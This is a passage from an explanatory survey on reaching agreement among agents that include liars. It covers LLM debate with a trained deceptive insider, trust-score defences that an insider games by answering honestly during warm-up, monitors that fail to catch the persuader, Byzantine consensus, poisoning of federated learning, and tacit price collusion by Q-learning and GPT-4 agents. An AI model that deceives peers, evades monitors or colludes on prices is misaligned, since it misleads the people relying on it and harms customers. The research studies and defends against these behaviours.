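The simplest protection in the equations is to make the honest agents harder to move by lowering the peer pull, ψ. In a fully connected group, where everyone responds to the same average, the final distance between two honest agents is 1 − ψ times their initial distance. At a peer pull of 0.8, they keep a fifth of their disagreement, and an insider with a fifth of the attention has a share of 0.54 in a group of six. Lowering the peer pull to 0.2 reduces the insider's share to 0.21, but the honest agents then keep four fifths of their disagreement. They resist the insider by giving little weight to any peer's opinion, which is the trade-off that Hussain and Nielbo found with prompts.

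In the experiments, honest agents were generally harder to mislead when they were instructed to be stubborn or persuasive. Persuasiveness helped most consistently, probably because honest agents that argue well draw attention away from the insider. Ministral 3 14B remained easy to mislead regardless of its instructions.

### Adjusting trust

Abedini and colleagues looked for a defence that makes honest agents give the insider less attention while staying open to one another. The system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers, then attaches the score to the agent's messages and tells the other agents to weigh them accordingly. The scores are based on each agent's first answers, given before other agents have influenced it.

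One version sets the trust scores with ten warm-up questions and then freezes them. It squares each agent's accuracy to sharpen the contrast, so an agent that gets 80% right has a trust score of 0.64. Another version has no warm-up and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the insider turned into wrong ones, averaged over the three positions. In the last two columns, the insider knows when the warm-up is and answers correctly until it ends.

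| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Spot checks | Warm-up, insider cheats | Warm-up and spot checks, insider cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up worked against a naive insider for all five models, and the spot checks worked for four. Against an insider that cheats, the frozen scores were far worse than no defence, because the group had instructions to follow its most trusted member. Adding spot checks reversed much of this loss, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

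The scheme also needs a central owner and a supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows. An insider that wants to sway only one decision could answer everything else honestly and keep a high score. Abedini and colleagues expect that catching such an insider would require more advanced tools.

### Insiders that learn to persuade

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the insider's share of attention is an input. Separate experiments test how much an insider can gain by arguing better.

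*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, placed one insider with instructions to argue for a wrong answer in debates between three agents. Each agent answered a multiple-choice question, read the others' answers and revised its own over three rounds, and a majority vote decided the result. Across four sets of questions, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 groups fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last. The accuracy of GPT-4o groups changed by between −6 and +9 points, and their members agreed with the insider less at the end than at the start.

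The insider's own vote counted, so it had to persuade only one of the other two agents. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help the groups recover. Larger groups were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy during the debate as smaller ones. A warning that one participant might be an adversary helped most but not all of the models.

Training the insider made little difference at first. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest GPT-4o agents started at random positions from 0 to 20 on a line and had ten rounds to gather at one point. With a fourth honest agent in the insider's place, they succeeded in 95% of games. An insider told to prevent agreement lowered this to 86%. Another insider, trained by trial and error on a simulation of the group, lowered it to 83%, having learned only where to stand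 and which ready-made message to send. Each figure comes from 500 games, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The trained insider did worse than the untrained one in five of the ten mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents.

Several of the same researchers then trained an insider that writes its own arguments. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model about twice the size of the insider's. In the gathering game, the honest agents agreed in 46% of games without an attack and in 14% with the trained insider. Much of that drop required no skill, since an insider that announced random positions lowered the rate to 30%. An insider that learned only which positions to announce lowered it to 23%, so the rest of the drop came from learning what to say.

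The debate shows more clearly how much the words matter. The group answered 400 difficult exam questions over three rounds, and only the honest agents' answers counted. All the insiders in the table argued for a wrong option chosen in advance. Ju and colleagues also had a language model read each finished transcript and try to name the insider.

| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy | Insider identified |
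|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Best of several arguments, after Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Strongest earlier trained persuader | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Ju and colleagues' trained insider | 25.4% | 13.0% |

Before training, the same small model with the same target and fixed answer had lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. Sticking to its answer and arguing as well as it could thus lowered accuracy by 8 points in three rounds. Training lowered it by another 29, and choosing among several drafts of each message with the help of a simulation of the honest agents lowered it by the remaining 6 or 7. A stubborn agent may need no skill to win over agreeable peers eventually, as Abedini and colleagues prove, but in a short debate with peers that have their own views, skill accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

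The transcripts contained little evidence that the monitor could use to identify the insider. In debates without any insider, the monitor accused an innocent agent 20.5% of the time, more often than it caught the trained insider. In 68.5% of debates, the insider led the honest majority to its chosen wrong answer without being identified.

Two features of the set-up favoured the attack. One of the three honest agents was instructed to be extremely suggestible, so the insider had to win over only one more for a majority. The insider also knew the honest agents' instructions and had learned from records of their past conversations. Still, the attack lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four sets of questions the insider had never seen, and rewording the honest agents' instructions weakened it only slightly. Its success in the gathering game varied more. It was the strongest attack on four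 of six other models, but against Gemma 3 12B the insider did no better than before its reinforcement learning.

Filtering messages gave partial protection. A rule that drops the least supported dissenting answer, similar to methods that discard extreme values, left the honest agents with 46% accuracy under attack. Two filters based on confidence and apparent reliability left them with 32% and 37%. Such filters screen for odd messages, but this insider's were fluent and on topic.

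Training the honest agents worked far better. Ju and colleagues showed them debates with an earlier version of the insider and rewarded replies that matched the agent's own answers without an attack. Accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%, and accuracy without an attack was 71.3%, so the training did not make the agents' ordinary answers worse. The agents also resisted the strongest earlier persuader, which was not used in their training. But nobody retrained the insider against these agents, and doing so might expose other weaknesses.

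### The trained insider in a network

Ju and colleagues also moved their insider around networks of six agents in the gathering game, without retraining it. The table gives the share of games in which the five honest agents agreed within 20 rounds. In the middle column, a neutral honest agent takes the insider's place.

| Network and position | Without insider | With insider |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 38% | 18% |
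| Hub of a star | 24% | 2% |
| Edge of a star, stubborn honest agent at the hub | 80% | 88% |

The insider was again most destructive at the hub, where the honest agents could communicate only through it. At the edge it did no harm, and agreement became slightly more common.

The stubborn hub explains the last row. It hardly moves, and the other honest agents hear from nobody else, so they converge towards its position, just as they would towards an immovable insider's. In this game, the agents can succeed by agreeing on any position. On a question with a right answer, the hub would also have to be right, like the expert who had counted the damaged boxes.

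## Reaching agreement when some participants lie

The committed agents and insiders discussed so far pushed the same answer on everyone. A participant can do a different kind of damage by telling one agent "yes" and another "no". Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, meaning that it may depart from the agreed procedure in any way, whether because it is malicious or because it is broken. Here, "liar" covers both cases.

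Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied the problem for computers that have to agree on the time or on a sensor reading. They proved that N participants can always reach agreement despite B liars if, and only if,

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A group therefore needs four members to cope with one liar and seven to cope with two. According to a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, people had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them.

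### Three generals and one traitor

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retold the problem as a story about an army. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who gave each of them a different order. The first lieutenant hears the same words in both cases, so he can't tell which is true. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, which means he has to attack in both cases.

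The second lieutenant can reason in the same way. If he receives the order to retreat, he has to retreat, whatever the first one tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further rounds of messages solves this, because the traitor can keep telling each lieutenant a consistent story.

Larger groups have the same problem when a third of their members lie. Suppose six generals had a method for coping with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

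### What a fourth participant adds

With four participants, one of whom is a liar, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, each participant sends its own number to the others. In the second, each passes on the numbers it received. Each participant then has three reports of any other participant's number, one from that participant and two from the others, and takes the majority. If there is no majority, it records a blank.

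Suppose D is the liar and tells A the number 10, B 20 and C 30. After the second round, A, B and C all have the reports 10, 20 and 30, so all three record a blank. If D tells A and B 10 but tells C 30, all three record 10. If C is the liar, A hears D's true number from both D and B, and they outvote C. The honest participants end up with identical lists and apply the same rule to them, so they reach the same decision. They may never find out who lied. The general procedure of Pease and colleagues takes one more round than there are liars.

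Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower the bound. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. Unforgeable signatures help because the second lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat. Honest participants can then agree on a list of everyone's entries, however many liars there are. But that list includes the liars' entries, so a majority vote over it is safe only if the honest participants outnumber the liars, which requires N ≥ 2B + 1.

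### Agreeing on a bad value, or never agreeing

Lamport and colleagues required that the loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors not be able to make them adopt a bad one. A group can meet either requirement and fail the other. In DeGroot's averaging model, one committed agent brings everyone to its number, even if that number is bad, while two committed agents that disagree prevent agreement.

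Checking whether a group has agreed is easier than defining a bad plan, which Lamport and colleagues did not try to do. They argued that if the generals vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can be called bad. That may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but it doesn't apply to questions of fact, where an answer can be wrong even if the group is evenly split.

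Work on numerical agreement requires only that the final number lie within the range of the honest participants' starting numbers. Even this guarantee holds only if the honest participants follow the procedure exactly, so it does not protect against an insider that persuades them to abandon a correct answer.

### Discarding the extremes

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) describes a simple way to meet that standard. In each round, every participant collects everyone's numbers, discards the B highest and the B lowest, and takes an average of the rest as its new number.

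Suppose seven agents report 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 100 and 100, and at most two of them are liars. The plain average is 38. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest leaves 13, 15 and 16, whose average is 14.67, inside the honest range of 10 to 16. The result always falls within the honest range, because only liars can report numbers outside it, and with at most two liars, any such numbers must be among the two highest or the two lowest. An agent that filters this way doesn't need to know who the liars are, but it also discards some honest reports, in this case the 10 and 12.

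The liars may send 0 instead of 100 to some agents. Those agents keep 10, 12 and 13 and move to their average, 11.67. The honest agents began up to 6 apart and are now at most 3 apart, and further rounds bring them closer. Dolev and colleagues average only some of the surviving numbers (the lowest and every B-th one after it), which lets them prove that the gap at least halves in every round if N ≥ 3B + 1.

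With one fewer honest agent, the liars can prevent agreement. Suppose two honest agents hold 10, two hold 16, and two liars report 10 to the first pair and 16 to the second. An agent at 16 sees 10, 10, 16, 16, 16 and 16, drops the two lowest and two highest numbers, and stays at 16. An agent at 10 stays at 10 for the same reason, and the disagreement can last forever. If a fifth honest agent joins at 16, the agents at 10 see four 10s and three 16s. After dropping two numbers from each end, they average 10, 10 and 16 and move to 12.

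All this assumes that the participants work in step and notice when a message is missing. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a slow participant looks the same as one that has stopped, and no procedure can guarantee exact agreement with even one faulty participant. Dolev and colleagues' method still produces approximate agreement, but it then needs N ≥ 5B + 1.

### Agents that hear only their neighbours

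In a sparse network, each agent sees only some of the others' numbers. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) adapts the filter to this case. Suppose at most F of any agent's neighbours lie. Each agent drops the F highest of the numbers above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It drops the F lowest of the numbers below its own in the same way, then averages the rest with its own number.

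Honest agents that follow this rule never leave the honest range, whatever the network looks like, but they may never agree, even if nobody lies. For example, eight agents might form two groups of four, with each agent in contact with its whole group and with two members of the other. Every agent in one group holds 10, and every agent in the other holds 16. If F is 2, every agent drops the two numbers from the other group and keeps its own. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it in two requires removing five agents.

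LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own set. The filter leads to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, but fails on some networks that are only 2F-robust. Suppose the agents with the highest numbers form one set, the agents with the lowest form another, and an agent in the high set has 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. At most F of these neighbours are liars, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower numbers. The agent drops only F low numbers, so at least one remains and lowers the agent's own number.

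The star from the previous section fails this condition even for a single liar, because the agents at its edge have only one neighbour. An edge agent that drops one extreme number in each direction ignores the hub.

Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, proved that checking a network for robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Building a robust network is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a network remains r-robust if every newcomer listens to at least r existing members. Zhang and colleagues also found that when links form independently at random, large networks become r-robust at about the same density at which they become r-connected.

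Liars can still influence the result despite filtering. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that a liar can pick a number within the range of the honest participants' values, keep reporting it, and potentially bring the whole group to it. That outcome would meet the formal standard even though the liar chose it.

### Language models that stall without a liar

These guarantees apply to programs that follow a fixed rule. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement without such a rule. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short reason, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents had voted to stop. The agents had no preference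 about which number won.

Without liars, agents running an ordinary program could agree after one round, because they all see the same proposals and could each choose the lowest. The language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs without a liar, which used groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

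The groups that failed to agree mostly ran out of time, and the prompt contributed to this. Qwen3-14B groups with no Byzantine agents reached agreement 75.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention such agents, and 59.1% of the time when it warned that there might be some. The warned groups also took twice as many rounds.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar made the success rate collapse. The groups again mostly ran out of time, and they seldom stopped on an invalid result. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the liars prevented agreement rather than corrupting the chosen value.

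This conclusion depends heavily on the liars' goal. They were told to keep the honest agents from agreeing, so the experiment is weak evidence about liars that try to get a particular number chosen. The voting rule also helped them. Stopping takes a two-thirds majority of all agents, including liars, so when three or four liars vote to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. With a single liar, six honest votes are enough, so the rule can't explain the collapse in that case.

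The small models are probably part of the reason too, since honest GPT-4o agents nearly always agreed in the gathering game of the previous section. Both tasks also require every honest agent to hold exactly the same number, while many of the earlier experiments counted a large majority as consensus.

### Putting a filter in front of the model

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) combined the two approaches. Their agents ran on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In each test, 15 honest agents and a growing number of liars had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and each agent saw only the previous round's proposals. In the filtered version, a few lines of ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals before the model read the rest and chose its own next number.

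Without the filter, groups agreed less often as liars joined, well before the eighth liar took the group past the 3B + 1 bound. With the filter, they agreed in about 100% of runs. The table shows a smaller test at three temperatures (levels of randomness), with ten runs per setting.

| Temperature | No liars, no filter | Two liars, no filter | Two liars, filter | Four liars, no filter | Four liars, filter |
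|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs are too few to make single cells reliable. In the row for 0.5, for example, four liars appear to do less harm than two. But the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is much too large to be chance. With six liars, no unfiltered group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

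The filter also worked when it removed more proposals than necessary. Anand and Pappas set it to discard the six highest and six lowest proposals when there were actually zero, two or four liars, and the groups agreed every time. Without a filter, they agreed 60%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The improvement from 60% to 100% in groups without a liar suggests that the filter does more than remove lies. Dropping twelve of the fifteen proposals leaves three that are close together, and a small model can probably settle on a number more easily from a short list.

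The filter also kept working past the 3B + 1 bound. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound means only that some adversary could defeat the group, not that every adversary will. Their adversary was weak because the liars aimed for the top or the bottom of the scale, which the filter removes, and did not know about the filter. They also broadcast one number to everybody, so the argument about the two lieutenants doesn't apply, because its traitor has to tell them different things. The liars in Berdoz and colleagues' game also told everybody the same thing, so neither experiment tests the situation for which Pease and colleagues proved their bound.

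Anand and Pappas measured only whether the honest agents ended up with the same number, not whether that number was reasonable. Their results therefore don't show how far a liar could move the outcome by keeping its values within the honest agents' range.

On a sparser network, the filter made little difference. Anand and Pappas checked every possible division of the agents and found that the network met the theoretical condition for up to four liars. Within that limit, the unfiltered groups already agreed most of the time. Anand and Pappas name agreement on plans and other structured decisions as the next step, which will need a different kind of filter because plans have no highest and lowest values to discard.

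### Machines that train one model together

Developers often spread the training of one model over many machines. In each round, a server sends out the model's current weights. Each machine uses its own data to calculate how the weights should change and returns this update, a list with one number per weight. The server averages the updates and applies the result. In federated learning, the machines belong to different owners, such as hospitals or phone users, and the data never leave those machines, so the server has no way to check whether an update is genuine.

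*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single liar can set a plain average to any value it likes. Suppose three honest machines send 1, 2 and 3 for one of a model's weights, and the liar wants the average to be 50. It sends 194, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 194) / 4 = 50. This works for every weight at once, and for weighted averages too, as long as the liar knows what the others send. Without that knowledge, it can still make the average useless by sending a huge number.

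One remedy is for the server to pick the single update closest to all the others. This works against one liar but not two. The first liar sends an update so far away that it shifts the centre of all the updates, and the second sends exactly that centre. The second liar's update is then the closest to all the others, so the server picks it.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid this with a rule called Krum, which ignores distant updates. With N machines and at most B liars, it works like this:

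1. For each update, the server finds the N − B − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

The rule requires N > 2B + 2. A liar that sends an extreme update gets a very high score, because it has too few near neighbours even if the other liars send similar updates. To be selected, a liar's update has to be close to honest ones.

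The other two standard rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle number for each weight, and the trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest, as in the example with seven agents. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) points out that the median, unlike Krum, doesn't require an estimate of the number of liars, and that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of machines instead of the square of that number.

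*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) calculates how accurate these rules can be. If a share α of m machines are liars and each machine has n training examples, the error of the trimmed mean is, up to logarithmic factors, about

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The first term is the error the liars cause. It shrinks only if each machine has more data or the share of liars falls, so adding more machines of the same kind doesn't remove it. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more machines join.

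### Liars that stay close to the honest updates

The rules differ most when the liars are subtle. The table applies the rules to one weight, for which the honest machines send 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16, an average of 13.2. Two liars send either 100 or 16.

| Rule | Both liars send 100 | Both liars send 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 38 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.67 | 14.67 |
| Median | 15 | 15 |
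| Krum | 12, 13 or 15 (a tie) | 16 |

All three robust rules do far better than the plain average against the crude attack, but worse than it against the subtle one. Krum does worst. Because the liars agree on a plausible number, they and the honest machine at 16 form a tighter cluster than the other honest machines do, which gives their updates the lowest score.

This attack works only because the honest machines send different values. If all five had sent 13, two liars at 16 could not have moved the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. In practice, honest updates can differ a great deal. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of hospitals whose scans reflect the patients of their region, and notes that most guarantees assume that honest updates lie close together. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, Krum's guarantee for seven machines and two liars holds only if a typical honest update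 misses the true direction by no more than about 14% of its length. Machines can get closer to the true direction by averaging over more examples, but that doesn't help if their data really are different.

No rule can remove the problem entirely. Suppose five machines send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are lying, the honest average is 0. But if those two belong to honest hospitals with unusual patients, and two of the five that sent 0 are lying, the honest average is 0.4. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so a rule that gives the correct average in the first case must be wrong by 0.4 in the second.

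Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state this limit in general form. In the worst case, the squared error of any rule is at least

B / (N − 2B)

times the variance of the honest updates. The factor is 0.125 for 10 liars among 100 machines and 2 for 40 liars. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This rule averages several of the updates with the lowest scores instead of applying only one, and practitioners already preferred it to Krum because it did better in tests. For 10 liars among 100 machines, their formulas put the worst-case factor between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it keeps 90 updates, and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The gap between these ranges and 0.125 shows how much room there may still be for better rules.

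Liars can do more damage when a model has more weights. Under the median or the trimmed mean, they can shift every weight by a small amount that looks normal on its own. A shift of 0.01 in each of a million weights moves the whole update by a distance of 10. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, without stronger assumptions about the data, the error of these two rules grows with the square root of the number of weights. Rules that process all the weights together can avoid this growth.

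As of August 2026, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) still lists Krum, the median and the trimmed mean among the standard rules, and reports the same tension between resisting liars and accommodating machines with unusual data. These rules all work only if the share of liars stays below a limit, which one operator can exceed by posing as many machines. Earlier work that the aircraft-engine study builds on proved that poisoned training data can do the same damage as a forged update, so a liar can do that damage while following the training procedure exactly.

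## Pricing algorithms that learn from one another

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between sellers. Two pricing agents that never exchange a message can still influence each other, because each sees the other's prices and learns which of its own prices earn the most. If both end up, without any agreement, charging more than they would under competition, economists call this tacit collusion. Each agent in this section learns from the profits that follow its own choices, rather than by copying other agents' policies or retraining on their output.

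### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple method for learning from reward by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let agents of this kind set prices in a simulated market. A situation was the pair of prices that two firms had charged in the last period, and an action was one of 15 possible prices. Each agent's table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A period goes like this:

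1. The agent finds the row of its table for the last pair of prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest value in that row or, now and then, a random price.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used.

The update is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row),

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight of the future. In the main tests, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 5.5, the agent earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.8. The new value is 0.85 × 5.5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.8) = 5.55.

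The last term makes collusion possible. A low price may earn a good profit today, but if the rival responds with a low price, the agent moves to a row with poor values. The entry for the low price then falls, and the agent chooses that price less often.

At first all choices are random. In the main tests, the share of random choices halved about every 173,000 periods.

### Between competition and monopoly

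The two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers buy one of the two or neither, and they favour the cheaper product without all switching to it. In the competitive benchmark, each firm charges the price that maximises its single-period profit given the other's price, and both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The table gives the profits implied by the demand formula.

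| | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The last row shows why high prices are hard to sustain. Each firm can gain at the other's expense by cutting its price, and if both keep doing so, they end up in the first row.

Calvano and colleagues place average profit π on a scale between the two benchmarks,

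Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π_N is the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. The result is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and usually stopped a session once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the main tests the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Collusion is also harder in theory when there are more competitors, but part of this decline comes from the method. With four firms the table has over 750,000 entries, and the agents had no extra time to explore it. When Calvano and colleagues allowed three firms more exploration, the gain rose to about 75%.

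### What happens after a price cut

Economists call high prices collusion only when a threat of punishment keeps them in place. High profits alone don't prove collusion, because agents that have learned badly may also charge too much. To look for such a threat, the experimenters waited until the agents had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both go back to setting prices as they had learned to.

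When both agents had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival responded by charging about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the episode ended after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profits of the agent that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both agents charged less than the forced price before raising their prices again, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

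The high prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. Agents made only modest gains if they had no memory, and so could not react to a price cut, or if they cared little about the future. At δ = 0.35 the gain was 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 prices available to the agents.

The two agents learn something resembling a convention. Prices differed between sessions, as did the agents' responses to a price cut. When the experimenters paired trained agents with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the new pairs developed their own arrangement. Testing one trained agent alone would therefore be a poor way to predict the prices it will reach with a particular rival.

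### The objection about training time

In a typical setting, the agents needed 850,000 periods to finish learning. If a period lasts five minutes, that is about eight years. Few firms would let a program charge random prices for so long, and a rival might exploit the program while it learned.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their agents in simulation first. The second reply is only partly convincing, because the profit gain fell so much when agents were paired with new partners. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, so the earlier training still sped up learning.

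The result may also depend on particular settings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which details as small as the exploration rule changed the outcome. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration within their own design, and the gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It was still around 70% with strongly fluctuating demand, very unequal costs or 100 possible prices. The result was weakest in a market that one firm entered and left at random, where the gain fell below 60% and punishments were so mild that many price cuts were profitable.

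### Language models skip the training

The objection about time applies much less to language models, which already have general knowledge of business and need no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

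Two versions of the instructions differed in a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first version and reached about 55% on Calvano's scale with the second. The hint gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first version also said in all 20 trials that undercutting sells more.

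A possible reason appears in the agents' notes, some of which express a wish to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of that kind. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore affect prices, but only slightly, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

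Evidence that language-model agents punish price cuts is also weaker than for Q-learning. When a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, agents with the first version of the instructions charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and those with the second charged about 0.002 less. These are correlations in ordinary play, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and recorded what followed. It is well established that language-model agents charge high prices, but the reason is less clear.

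Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. The average profit works out at 43% on Calvano's scale, and the median at 60%. Profits were lower than GPT-4's under the same instructions.

A merchant would be unlikely to discover this by asking, because ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, answered that it would not help sellers collude. Telling GPT-4 agents to prefer early profits to late ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, even though the instruction should discourage collusion by weakening the threat of future punishment.

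Collusion can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves.

### When the sellers are not alike

Most of these experiments have an agent compete with a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, all of which ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" agents to maximise it over a short one.

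| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Patient and myopic | 10% |
| One with less access to the rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

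Differences in patience, data or method weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports price leadership between agents built on different vendors' models, without anyone telling them which should lead. Using a different model in every shop therefore does not by itself prevent collusion.

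The figure for three sellers goes against the usual expectation that more competitors mean lower prices. This may be partly because the competitive price usually falls as sellers are added, leaving more room for prices to rise above it.

Evidence from real markets is indirect. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. That fits collusion better than simple skill at pricing, since a program that priced well should help its owner whatever competitors use. Fish and colleagues cite 2026 work by Adams and co-authors, in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Better knowledge of customers could explain that without collusion. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider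 these deployments too recent for large-scale public data.

### Teaching a learner what to do

In the experiments so far, all the agents adapt. An agent that knows its opponent is a learner can do better by choosing actions that influence what the opponent learns. The table shows a small game between such an agent, the leader, and a learner. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

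| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

In a single round, Up earns the leader one point more than the alternative, whatever the learner does. The learner's best reply to Up is Left, so the leader gets 2 points. Two ordinary learners would also end up playing Up and Left.

Suppose that the learner always picks the action that would have earned it more over all past rounds, and that the leader has played Up ten times. Left would have earned the learner 10 points and Right nothing. If the leader switches to Down, Right gains a point per round and catches up with Left after ten rounds. The leader earns 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds, a total loss of ten points. From then on the learner plays Right and the leader earns 3 a round, so the leader recovers the loss within another ten rounds.

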